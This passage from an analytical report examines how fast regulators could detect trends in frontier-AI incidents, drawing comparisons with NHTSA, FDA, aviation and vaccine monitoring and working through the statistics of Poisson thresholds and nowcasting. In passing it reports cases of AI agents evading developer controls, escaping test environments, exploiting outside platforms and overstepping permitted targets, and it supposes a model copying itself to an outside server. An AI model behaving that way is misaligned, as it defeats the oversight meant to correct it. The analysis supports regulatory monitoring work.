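Being one analyst short can add months to the analysis lag. Suppose one analyst needs 21 days for each report, as in the opening example, and two reports arrive every month. The analyst finishes about 17 in a year while 24 come in. By the end of December, six or seven reports are waiting, and a new one will wait about 20 weeks before anyone starts on it. A second analyst would prevent this backlog.

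The 21-day assumption may be optimistic for a complicated case. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, four to six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A state investigation that covered the May warnings and the company's response would probably have taken longer.

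A broader reporting duty would increase regulators' workload. The Governor of California wants to expand safety incident reporting, and OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control. One analyst spending 21 days on each of 80 cases would need more than four and a half years. Many cases would need only a quick look, but someone would have to identify them.

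For now the problem may be too few reports. Mission Local's account of the August hearing gives no count of reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when the law passed. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope, saying the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

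The January report should contain the first official count. It could be zero, even though the Governor of California referred in November to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A zero could mean that developers complied fully, since most of those incidents probably fell below the reporting threshold, or that a developer failed to report one that met it.

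## What other safety regulators achieve

No AI incident office has yet published a count of its cases, so nobody can say how long a case takes to close. Regulators of cars, medical devices, aircraft and vaccines have worked for decades, and auditors and researchers have measured some of that work. Companies in these fields generally have days or weeks to report, while an official finding often takes a year or more. Vaccine monitoring is much faster, but it depends on conditions that are hard to reproduce.

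### Cars: five days to report, 617 to evaluate

The closest match to the AI reporting laws is a standing order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It covers crashes involving automated driving systems, which can do all the driving, and the more advanced driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five calendar days to report a serious crash. A crash is serious if somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For a car that was driving itself, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle is towed away. Reports of lesser crashes of self-driving cars, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage, are due by the 15th of the following month, which gives the company between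 15 and 45 days.

Both periods run from "notice", which the order defines as information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. This leaves much less room for delay than California's "discovering", because a company that spent a month deciding whether a serious crash qualified would already be late. The penalty for a late report also grows with the delay. At the maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, it would exceed California's $1 million limit after 36 days.

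The drawback of early reports is that they may be incomplete, as NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, its guide to the data. Companies must send an update if they learn more, but they don't have to seek out more information.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, with the company's name, the vehicle model and the month of the crash, whereas California's annual report will be anonymised. But a carmaker can ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automated system, which an analyst would need to tell whether an update had made the car safer. The agency doesn't collect fleet sizes or mileage, so analysts can't calculate crash rates from its data alone. And a carmaker whose cars transmit detailed data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

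Investigations take far longer than reports. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that all but one of the 27 defect investigations it examined from 2018 and 2019 had missed NHTSA's targets. Preliminary evaluations, the usual first stage, had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120. Engineering analyses, which go deeper, had averaged 1,001 days against a target of 365.

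Eleven of the 27 cases were still open when the auditors counted, so the true averages must be higher. Preliminary evaluations averaged a shorter 296 days in a sample of eight investigations from 2021, but half of those investigations were still open, and they had started too recently to have lasted as long as those in the older sample.

Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time, among other things. In one case, the paperwork granting a manufacturer an extension was finished four months after the documents had been due. Hiring did not clearly help. The defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year as before. The new staff may have been busy with complaints, which exceeded 75,000 in 2019, but the wait might not halve if a state doubles its number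 of incident analysts.

The averages exaggerate how long dangerous cars go unrepaired. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall before the agency opened one. Sophie Shulman, then the agency's deputy head, said in response to the audit that NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before making a manufacturer fix a defect (Insurance Journal, 2023).

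Some recent cases support Shulman. NHTSA opened an evaluation of the self-driving company Avride on 6 May 2026, after identifying 16 crashes, and received the company's recall 106 days later, on 20 August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The agency can respond even faster to a single alarming event. After one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, Waymo filed its crash report on 28 January 2026, according to NHTSA (2026), and the agency had opened an investigation by the end of the month.

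### Waymo's school bus fix

Another Waymo case shows that finding out whether a fix has worked can take much longer. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around it while children were getting off. The car hit nobody, so the crash-reporting order did not apply. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of the event from the media and opened an investigation 25 days later. The agency had only one reported incident, but because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it concluded that there had probably been others.

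Waymo released new software on 5 November and had it on every affected car by 17 November, according to the recall listing *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). That was 56 days after the Atlanta incident and 16 days before NHTSA sent its formal questions on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reported this 50 days later. An update to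 the driving software would not necessarily prevent a mistake by a remote assistant.

NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, 354 days after Waymo finished installing it. By then NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

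In the meantime, the agency's original investigation was collecting the later incidents. But the school district had reported within weeks that the fix was failing, and the official question came almost a year later. An AI developer can likewise patch a model in days, and a regulator that treats the patch as the end of the matter may miss that it isn't working.

### Medical devices: late reports are often very late

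The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction after learning of it, and five working days in urgent cases, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how often companies comply, using about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive gives the breakdown:

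| Time from the manufacturer's awareness to the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total is correct only if it includes reports with unusable dates. About 600,000 reports were provably late, or 16% of those whose dates can be checked.

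Two thirds of those late reports took more than six months, and an AI developer might replace its leading model three times in that period. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so even one with poor reporting procedures could distort a state's whole picture of AI incidents.

These reports are the most common starting point for the FDA's public warnings about devices, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*. The study measured only how long manufacturers took to report, so its figures exclude the time the FDA then takes to analyze the reports.

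Drug companies do better under a shorter deadline. They have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects, the same period that California gives AI developers. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that fewer than 10% of reports were late. Reports involving a death are the most urgent, but they were more likely to be late than others, possibly because companies investigate deaths more carefully before filing.

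Carmakers also miss deadlines. One of the investigations NHTSA opened in 2025 concerned an alleged failure to comply with the crash-reporting order, according to *Open for Business*, a review by the law firm Sidley.

### Aviation: thirty days for the facts, a year for the cause

Aviation investigators report the early facts of an accident separately from the explanation. Under international rules, the country investigating an accident sends a preliminary report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) within 30 days, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If it can't, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety problems found.

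Many countries fall short of this. *Driving Safety*, a 2025 paper by the international associations of airlines (IATA), aerospace manufacturers (ICCAIA) and pilots (IFALPA), found that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had resulted in a final report. Some investigations into the 2023 accidents may still have been under way when the associations counted. The associations blame a lack of money, expertise and independence from government.

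The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has more resources than most safety bodies, but still takes a year or more to investigate a major accident. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people, the board took about a year to adopt its final report, which made 50 recommendations. In July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that many of the safety gaps remained, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

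In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) met to determine the cause 536 days later, on 24 June 2025, a meeting mentioned in its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had grounded similar aircraft the day after the accident. Officials could do this without knowing why the part had failed, because they could see which part it was and which other aircraft had it.

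The Washington collision also shows that incident reports do little good if nobody analyses them. According to FedScoop, the board found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had multiple opportunities to identify the risk of such a collision, and it blamed the accident partly on poor data practices and information-sharing.

### Vaccines: a new analysis every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several large health care organisations, can look for vaccine side effects every week. Researchers first list the illnesses they will watch for and how many days after a dose each might appear. The organisations' computers then add new vaccinations and diagnoses from patients' records, and the researchers compare the number of cases within those days with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect. Because weekly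 testing creates many chances for a false alarm, the researchers require stronger evidence than they would for a single test.

*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein et al., 2021) describes a system that monitored 23 serious outcomes across 11.8 million doses in the first half-year of the COVID-19 vaccines. The main analysis compared people in the three weeks after a dose with vaccinated people whose last dose was less recent, and no outcome crossed the threshold for an alarm. But when the researchers looked separately at people aged 12 to 39, they found extra cases of heart inflammation in the first week after a dose. The main analysis had diluted the effect by including older people and later weeks. A system with excellent data can still miss a problem if its designers choose the wrong group or period.

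Influenza vaccines are the best comparison for AI because manufacturers update them every year. Weekly monitoring can produce a result while people are still getting the current version. In the 2010–11 season, for example, it detected an increase in fever-related seizures among young children.

The partnership can work at this speed because it knows how many people received each vaccine and when. An analyst can learn little from ten seizures without knowing whether they followed a thousand doses or a million. NHTSA's crash data lack an equivalent figure because companies don't have to report their mileage.

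It also helps that doctors record seizures in much the same way everywhere, so a computer can count them without anyone investigating each case. Model deception has no standard definition that would allow this.

Finally, the records arrive automatically because clinics enter them to treat patients and bill for the work, whether or not anybody suspects the vaccine caused harm. The count therefore doesn't depend on a manufacturer deciding to report. AI developers have comparable records in their usage logs, which could show how many tasks a model had performed as well as what went wrong. The American states' minimum incident form doesn't include usage figures.

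Weekly analysis finds patterns that may have innocent explanations, so researchers still have to check medical records and rule out coincidence. This can take much longer than a week.

### Lag as a share of product life

The table divides each lag by the product's lifetime. The lifetimes are round assumptions: 15 years for a car, six for a generation of Waymo's driving system, ten for an implanted device, 25 for an airliner and one for an influenza vaccine. The last column multiplies each ratio by 60 to give the equivalent lag, in days, for AI models released sixty days apart.

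| Case | Reporting deadline | Lag in days | Lag as share of product life | Same share of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, preliminary evaluation | 5 days for serious automated-driving crashes | 617, analysis only | 11% | 7 days |
| Car, engineering analysis | As above | 1,001, analysis only | 18% | 11 days |
| Waymo school bus, event to fix | None, as there was no crash | 56 | 3% | 1.5 days |
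| Implanted device, very late report | 30 days | More than 180, reporting only | More than 5% | 3 days |
| Airliner, final report on time | 30 days for the preliminary report | 365 | 4% | 2.4 days |
| Airliner, door plug finding | As above | 536 | 6% | 3.5 days |
| Influenza vaccine, weekly analysis | None needed for automatic records | 7, one analysis cycle | 2% | 1.2 days |
| AI model, the invented example | 15 days in California | 74 | 123% | 74 days |

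Auditors criticised NHTSA for taking 617 days over preliminary evaluations. If a car lasts 15 years, an AI regulator would have to finish its analysis in about seven days to take the same share of a sixty-day release interval. If a car lasts ten years, the regulator would have about ten days. California's fifteen-day reporting window alone is 25% of that interval, a larger share than NHTSA's engineering analyses take of a car's life. New York's 72-hour window is 5%.

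These ratios make the older regulators look better partly because the products they regulate change slowly. A report on an airliner's door plug is still useful after 18 months because the same aircraft are still flying. Surgeons may still be implanting a device a year after the first complaint, and patients who already have one may keep it for another decade. Delays in these fields cause deaths, but the findings seldom become irrelevant.

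Delay in reaching a finding about an AI model may do less damage than the ratio suggests. A defective car stays on the road until its owner brings it in for repair, but a developer can change a model on its own servers for every user at once. Moving customers to a successor without the fault removes the danger, even if no official ever works out the cause.

But a new version does not always remove an old fault. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November, so any finding about its September incident would have applied to an old version. The finding would still have been useful a year later, because the cars kept passing school buses.

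## Whether a trend can be seen before the next release

A finding that outlasts a software update is still useful, but a regulator that wants to warn people about a particular model has to finish before its successor ships. The time available is what remains of the release interval after three delays:

usable window = release interval − discovery lag − time taken to report − analysis lag

Officials can analyse an incident before the next release only if it happens within a certain number of days after the current model's release.

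### Seven days out of sixty

Suppose a developer replaces its leading model every 60 days, the average for Anthropic's Opus line. It discovers an incident after eight days, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, and takes the full 15 days that California allows to report it. Officials then need 30 days to produce a finding, the time aviation investigators have for a preliminary report. These steps take 53 days, so an incident must occur within seven days of the model's release for officials to have a finding by the time its successor comes out.

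| Reporting and analysis | Calculation | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day report, 30-day analysis | 60 − 8 − 15 − 30 | 7 days |
| 72-hour report, 30-day analysis | 60 − 8 − 3 − 30 | 19 days |
| 15-day report, 7-day analysis | 60 − 8 − 15 − 7 | 30 days |
| 72-hour report, 7-day analysis | 60 − 8 − 3 − 7 | 42 days |
| 15-day report, yearly analysis (average wait of 182 days) | 60 − 8 − 15 − 182 | None (−145 days) |

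Moving from California's reporting deadline to New York's adds 12 days to the time available before the next release. Cutting the analysis to a week, the pace of vaccine monitoring, adds 23 days. With a yearly analysis, even an incident on the day a model is released would typically produce a finding 145 days after the next model's launch.

The result is also sensitive to the release interval and the time to discovery. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.7 after 42 days, and with that interval the result in the first row of the table is −11 days. If discovery takes 54 days, which is how long OpenAI's agents had been evading its controls before the July alert, the result is −4 days even with the fastest reporting and analysis in the table.

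### How many incidents make a trend

A usable window must also contain enough incidents for an analyst to notice a change. Independent incidents arrive unevenly even when the underlying rate is steady. If they average one every 60 days, some 60-day periods will have none and others two or three.

Under the Poisson distribution, if the average number of incidents is m, the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The table applies this formula to a steady average of one incident per 60 days and to an average that has tripled.

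| Incidents in 60 days | Chance if the average is still 1 | Chance if the average is now 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 35.3% |

To limit false alarms, analysts commonly set the threshold at the lowest count that a steady rate would reach less than 5% of the time. A steady rate produces three or more incidents 8.0% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time, so the threshold has to be four. A rate that has tripled reaches four only 35% of the time, so an analyst would miss the increase in almost two cases out of three.

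The same calculation works for shorter windows. At a steady rate of one incident per 60 days, the average over seven days is 7 ÷ 60 = 0.117 incidents. The chance of at least one incident is 11.0% and the chance of at least two is 0.6%, so the alarm threshold is two. If the rate triples, the average rises to 0.35 and the chance of two or more incidents is 1 − e^(−0.35) × (1 + 0.35) = 4.9%.

A rise in the incident rate is easier to detect when incidents are more frequent. At a steady rate of ten incidents per 60 days, the chance of 15 or more in that period is 8.3% and the chance of 16 or more is 4.9%, so the alarm threshold is 16. If the rate doubles to 20, the count reaches 16 about 84% of the time.

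| Window | Alarm level, steady rate of 1 per 60 days | Chance of an alarm if the rate triples | Alarm level, steady rate of 10 per 60 days | Chance of an alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 | 5% | 4 | 21% |
| 19 days | 2 | 25% | 7 | 45% |
| 30 days | 3 | 19% | 10 | 54% |
| 42 days | 3 | 35% | 13 | 64% |
| 60 days (no delay at all) | 4 | 35% | 16 | 84% |

For rare incidents, the 19-day window does better than the 30-day one because the alarm level has to be a whole number of incidents. Two incidents are just unusual enough to trigger the alarm in 19 days (4.1%) but not in 30 (9.0%), so the longer window needs three. The difference has no practical meaning, but it shows how much a single report can matter when there are so few.

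The number of frontier incidents per year is uncertain. If the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI allegedly reported were spread over one year, they would average about 13 every 60 days, close to the counts on the right-hand side of the table. Critical safety incidents as SB 53 defines them are far rarer, and even the counts on the left-hand side may be too high for them.

These chances also hold only if the analyst knows the old rate exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the previous model's record, which is just as short. Suppose the old model had one incident in 60 days and the new one had three in the same length of time. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the four incidents would be equally likely to fall in either period, and there would be a 31% chance of three or more falling in the second. An increase from 10 incidents to 20 is stronger evidence, because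 the same calculation gives 4.9%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

Trends are harder to detect when incidents cluster. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked whether real incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. For self-driving cars, the variance was 1.2 times the mean, which is close to Poisson. Deepfake incidents were more clustered, with a comparable ratio of 1.85, because one famous case can set off a spike. Agents that share a message board might also fail together. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many, so the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700.

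An office could lower its alarm level. In the seven-day window, acting on a single incident would raise the chance of catching a tripled rate from 5% to 30%, but it would also cause a false alarm in 11% of intervals. Drug regulators have worked with this trade-off for years. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that very low thresholds produce more alarms than staff can investigate, leaving less time for the real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of harmful side effects. False alarms also become more likely as an office tracks more things. If it tracked four kinds of incident at each of five developers, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each of the 20 combinations, at least one false alarm would occur in 64% of release intervals.

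Pooling several model generations gives the analyst more incidents to count. Over 360 days, a steady rate of one incident per 60 days produces six on average and puts the alarm threshold at 11. A tripled rate reaches that threshold 97% of the time. But by then the developer has released six models, and the pooled count cannot show which of them raised the rate. Pooling is therefore better for assessing a developer's whole record than for warning about its current model.

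### Why the latest count is too low

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator has received reports of every incident in the window before anyone counts them. An analyst who counts earlier will miss some reports, mostly about the latest incidents. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can completely hide a rise in incidents.

Suppose incidents double from six in one 30-day month to 12 in the next, and an analyst counts reports at the end of the second month. Also suppose the time from an incident to its report averages 30 days and follows an exponential distribution, so many reports come quickly and a few take months. The chance that a report is still missing after t days is e^(−t/30).

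Incidents in the second month are between 0 and 30 days old when the analyst counts. Averaging e^(−t/30) over those ages gives 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632, so 63% of their reports are still missing. Incidents in the first month are between 30 and 60 days old, and the same average is e^(−1) − e^(−2) = 0.233, so 23% of their reports are missing.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 6 | 12 |
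| Share still unreported | 23.3% | 63.2% |
| Share reported | 76.7% | 36.8% |
| Reports the analyst has, on average | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The number of incidents has doubled, but the analyst sees a slight fall. A CDC tutorial shows the same effect in simulated hospital admissions. The curve of reported cases matches the true curve for older dates, then bends downward near the present.

Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, estimating how many recent events have happened but not yet reached the record. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* describes the data as a "reporting triangle". Each row is a day on which events happened, and each column is the number of days before they were reported. Old rows are complete, while the newest has only one entry. Nowcasting estimates the missing entries from the pattern of delays in the complete rows.

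The simplest correction is to divide each count by the share of reports that should have arrived. Here 4.6 ÷ 0.767 = 6 and 4.4 ÷ 0.368 = 12, which recovers the true figures. This requires only the incident date, which is on the states' reporting forms, and the date each form arrived, which the office knows. But without a discovery date, an analyst who saw the delay shorten could not tell whether developers were noticing incidents sooner or filing faster.

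The correction works only if the analyst knows the delays. If the analyst believes reports take 15 days on average when they take 30, the estimates become 4.9 and 7.8, and a doubling looks like a rise of 59%. If the analyst believes they take 60 days, the estimates become 8.8 and 20.7, and the same doubling looks like a rise of 135%.

A change in the law could produce a false alarm in the same way. If incidents hold steady at 12 a month and a new reporting deadline cuts the average delay from 30 days to 15 for incidents in the second month, more of that month's reports will have arrived by the time of the count. An analyst who still assumes the old delay would therefore estimate 18.5 incidents instead of 12. Analysts who compare incidents from before and after New York's 72-hour rule takes effect should expect some distortion of this kind.

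Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, measured how much error a wrong estimate of the reporting delay can cause. Across more than 29,000 cases from the first weeks of the pandemic, the average time from first symptoms to a report rose from about six days to nine within a month. Their nowcast for early April 2020 showed new illnesses levelling off from about 20 March, while daily reports were still climbing. An AI incident office would want similarly early notice of a change in trend.

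They also tested several versions of the method on artificial data in which the delays changed over time. A version that assumed constant delays gave 95% prediction intervals that contained the true number only 53% of the time. A version that let the delays change every two weeks gave intervals that contained it 95% of the time. But they warn that a very recent change in delays is hard to tell from a change in the epidemic, because so few reports have arrived. They did not publish estimates for the latest two days.

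AI incident offices will have far fewer cases to learn from. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health* (2026) explains that nowcasts are most accurate when delays are stable and predictable, and that they are difficult early in an outbreak, while officials are still setting up data collection. A new reporting law creates similar conditions. Delays may also differ by source. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found that delays in reporting political violence in Africa differed greatly between countries. If delays differ as much between AI developers, an office would need to estimate a separate pattern for each developer, perhaps from two or three reports.

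Chance also has a larger effect on the estimate when there are few reports. In the 30-day example, each report from the latest month counts as 2.7 incidents, so two extra reports would raise the estimate by more than five incidents. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by up to five, although half of the recent incidents had entered their database within a day. For self-driving cars, the average reporting delay was 170 days, nearly three times the interval between frontier model releases.

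### More incidents or more use?

Even a complete count of incidents can mislead, because it depends on how much people use the model. Use of a new model can grow quickly in its first weeks, during the usable window. If a model causes one incident per million tasks and its use grows from 6 million tasks in the first month to 12 million in the second, incidents rise from 6 to 12. The count doubles, as in the previous example, even though the model has not become more dangerous.

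With a steady rate of ten incidents per 60 days and a 30-day window, the alarm goes off 54% of the time if danger doubles. It goes off just as often if use doubles and danger stays the same, so an analyst who has only the count cannot tell which change happened.

Drug regulators face the same problem whenever a medicine goes on sale. The European Medicines Agency lists rapid early uptake and publicity about unfounded safety fears among the ordinary reasons for a rise in reports. It notes that tests comparing the latest count with earlier ones don't account for changes in how many patients take the drug.

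One method from drug safety monitoring does not need usage figures. Analysts take the share of a medicine's reports that concern a particular side effect and divide it by the same share for all other medicines. For AI, suppose 6 of 20 reports about one model concern deception, compared with 10 of 100 reports about all other models. The ratio is 30% ÷ 10% = 3, which would justify a closer look however many people use the model. But the method needs a database with many reports, and an unusual mix of incidents in the reports about other models can distort the ratio.

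The more direct solution is to divide incidents by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Two studies from 2026 tried this with AI incidents.

Abraham and colleagues started with self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. From December 2020 to November 2024, the companies drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode, and the AI Incident Database, which relies on news stories, recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests the cars were not becoming more dangerous. However, the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the incidents came from several states while the miles came only from California.

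The comparison between news stories and mandatory reports is more worrying for anyone who relies on public databases. The two monthly series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. When the researchers sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents counted from news stories rose because the suspension itself attracted coverage.

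Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub and adjusted for public attention using Google searches. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. An exposure measure may therefore reveal a change sooner, but this analysis looked back over 103 months of data and assumes that tool popularity is a fair proxy for use.

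*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately and compares the two trends. Its main example is Americans talking to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Exposure is the number of such conversations, and harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

No source gives a count of these conversations, so the researchers estimated their number from partial data. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had graded its models' responses. The researchers combined this information with figures on weekly users, market share and the proportion of users in the United States, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

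| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, harm grew but each conversation became safer, a pattern the researchers call "mitigating". The database alone would suggest that the problem had grown sixfold. In an "escalating" pattern, harm per use rises while use grows or holds steady. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they found a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, a 9.8% probability that it was escalating, and a 31.6% probability that the data could not support any label.

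That is a fairly weak result for a comparison of two full years. It also depends heavily on OpenAI's own grading, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the estimated share of bad responses. Still, it is much better than the raw count, and the method's assumptions are visible.

Yearly averages also hide the effect of individual models. The estimated share of bad responses was about 60% until July 2025. It fell to 20% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after an update. Yearly figures make these two sudden improvements look like a gradual one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise that reverses within a period. With a new model every two months, a fault could appear and disappear between yearly comparisons.

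A frontier incident office would also have to choose the right measure of exposure. The Hugging Face attack came out of internal tests, so customer numbers are irrelevant to it, and the hours that agents ran with some route to the internet would be more informative. For deliberate misuse there may be no usable figure, since attackers don't announce their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could classify neither.

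### When one incident is enough

A regulator may not need to see a trend before acting. A single report showing that a model copied itself to an outside server would be reason enough to act without waiting for more.

Medicine has long relied on single cases. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, notes that doctors can sometimes identify rare side effects only through case reports. A study would need more than 3,000 patients to detect a side effect that occurs in one in 1,000. With 3,000 patients, the average number of cases would be three, and by the Poisson formula the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. *Case reports in medical education* adds that such reports have sometimes led to a drug's withdrawal from the market.

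Companies have also stopped using AI systems after single events. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018, and Cruise halted its service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. According to Abraham and colleagues, the response was quick because a few identifiable companies controlled the cars. A few identifiable companies likewise control the frontier models that run on their own servers, but not the open-weight models that thousands of people have downloaded.

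A single case is persuasive when it leaves little doubt about the cause. The medical review *Natural and iatrogenic ocular manifestations of rheumatoid arthritis* reproduces the World Health Organization's criteria, which class a drug as the "certain" cause of a reaction if the timing fits, no other illness or drug explains the reaction, and the patient responds plausibly when doctors withdraw the drug. If necessary, doctors give the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) uses similar tests to judge the strength of a case and has a separate category, the "emerging safety issue", for problems that may need prompt action.

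A developer can rerun a model thousands of times in a sealed environment, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its permitted targets in 48% of cases in OpenAI's test, so ten runs would almost certainly reproduce that fault. Rerunning a model after one real incident can therefore produce a measured failure rate within days, without waiting for more people to be harmed. This works less well for rare faults, because it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. It also requires the developer's cooperation or direct access to the model.

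The argument also holds for events previously so rare that a single occurrence is surprising. By the 5% standard used above, one incident in 60 days is enough for an alarm if such incidents used to happen less than once in about three years. Most of the critical safety incidents in the state laws should meet this test. A death after a developer loses control of a model would justify an investigation without anyone calculating a rate first.

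A single case is much weaker evidence when the outcome often has other causes. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some would harm themselves whether or not they had used one. One such case can justify examining the conversation and fixing an obvious failure, but it cannot show that one model is more dangerous than another. The same applies to ordinary coding errors, bad medical advice and failed safeguards, which occur at some rate with every model.

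A single incident also cannot show whether a repair has worked. Officials need to compare how often the fault occurred before and after the repair, and a short period without incidents is weak evidence of success. If a model causes ten incidents every 60 days and the developer installs a patch that does nothing, there is still a 31% chance that the following week will pass without an incident.

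## Ways to shorten the lag, and what each costs

In the previous section's example, officials had a usable window of seven days. The developer released a model every 60 days, took eight days to discover an incident and 15 to report it, and officials needed 30 more to analyse it. Each row of the table changes one of those figures and keeps the rest.

| Change | Days gained | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
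| None | 0 | 7 days |
| Monitoring finds the incident after one day | 7 | 14 days |
| The developer reports a near miss that it notices two weeks before the harm | 22 | 29 days |
| The developer reports within 72 hours, and officials start work at once | 12 | 19 days |
| Officials sort reports on arrival, which removes a seven-day queue | 7 | 14 days |
| Officials act on a preset trigger three days after the report | 27 | 34 days |
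| The successor's release slips by 30 days | 30 | 37 days |

Time saved at different stages adds up. If a developer found an incident in one day and reported it in three, and officials decided what to do in another three, the window would be 53 days.

### Finding incidents sooner

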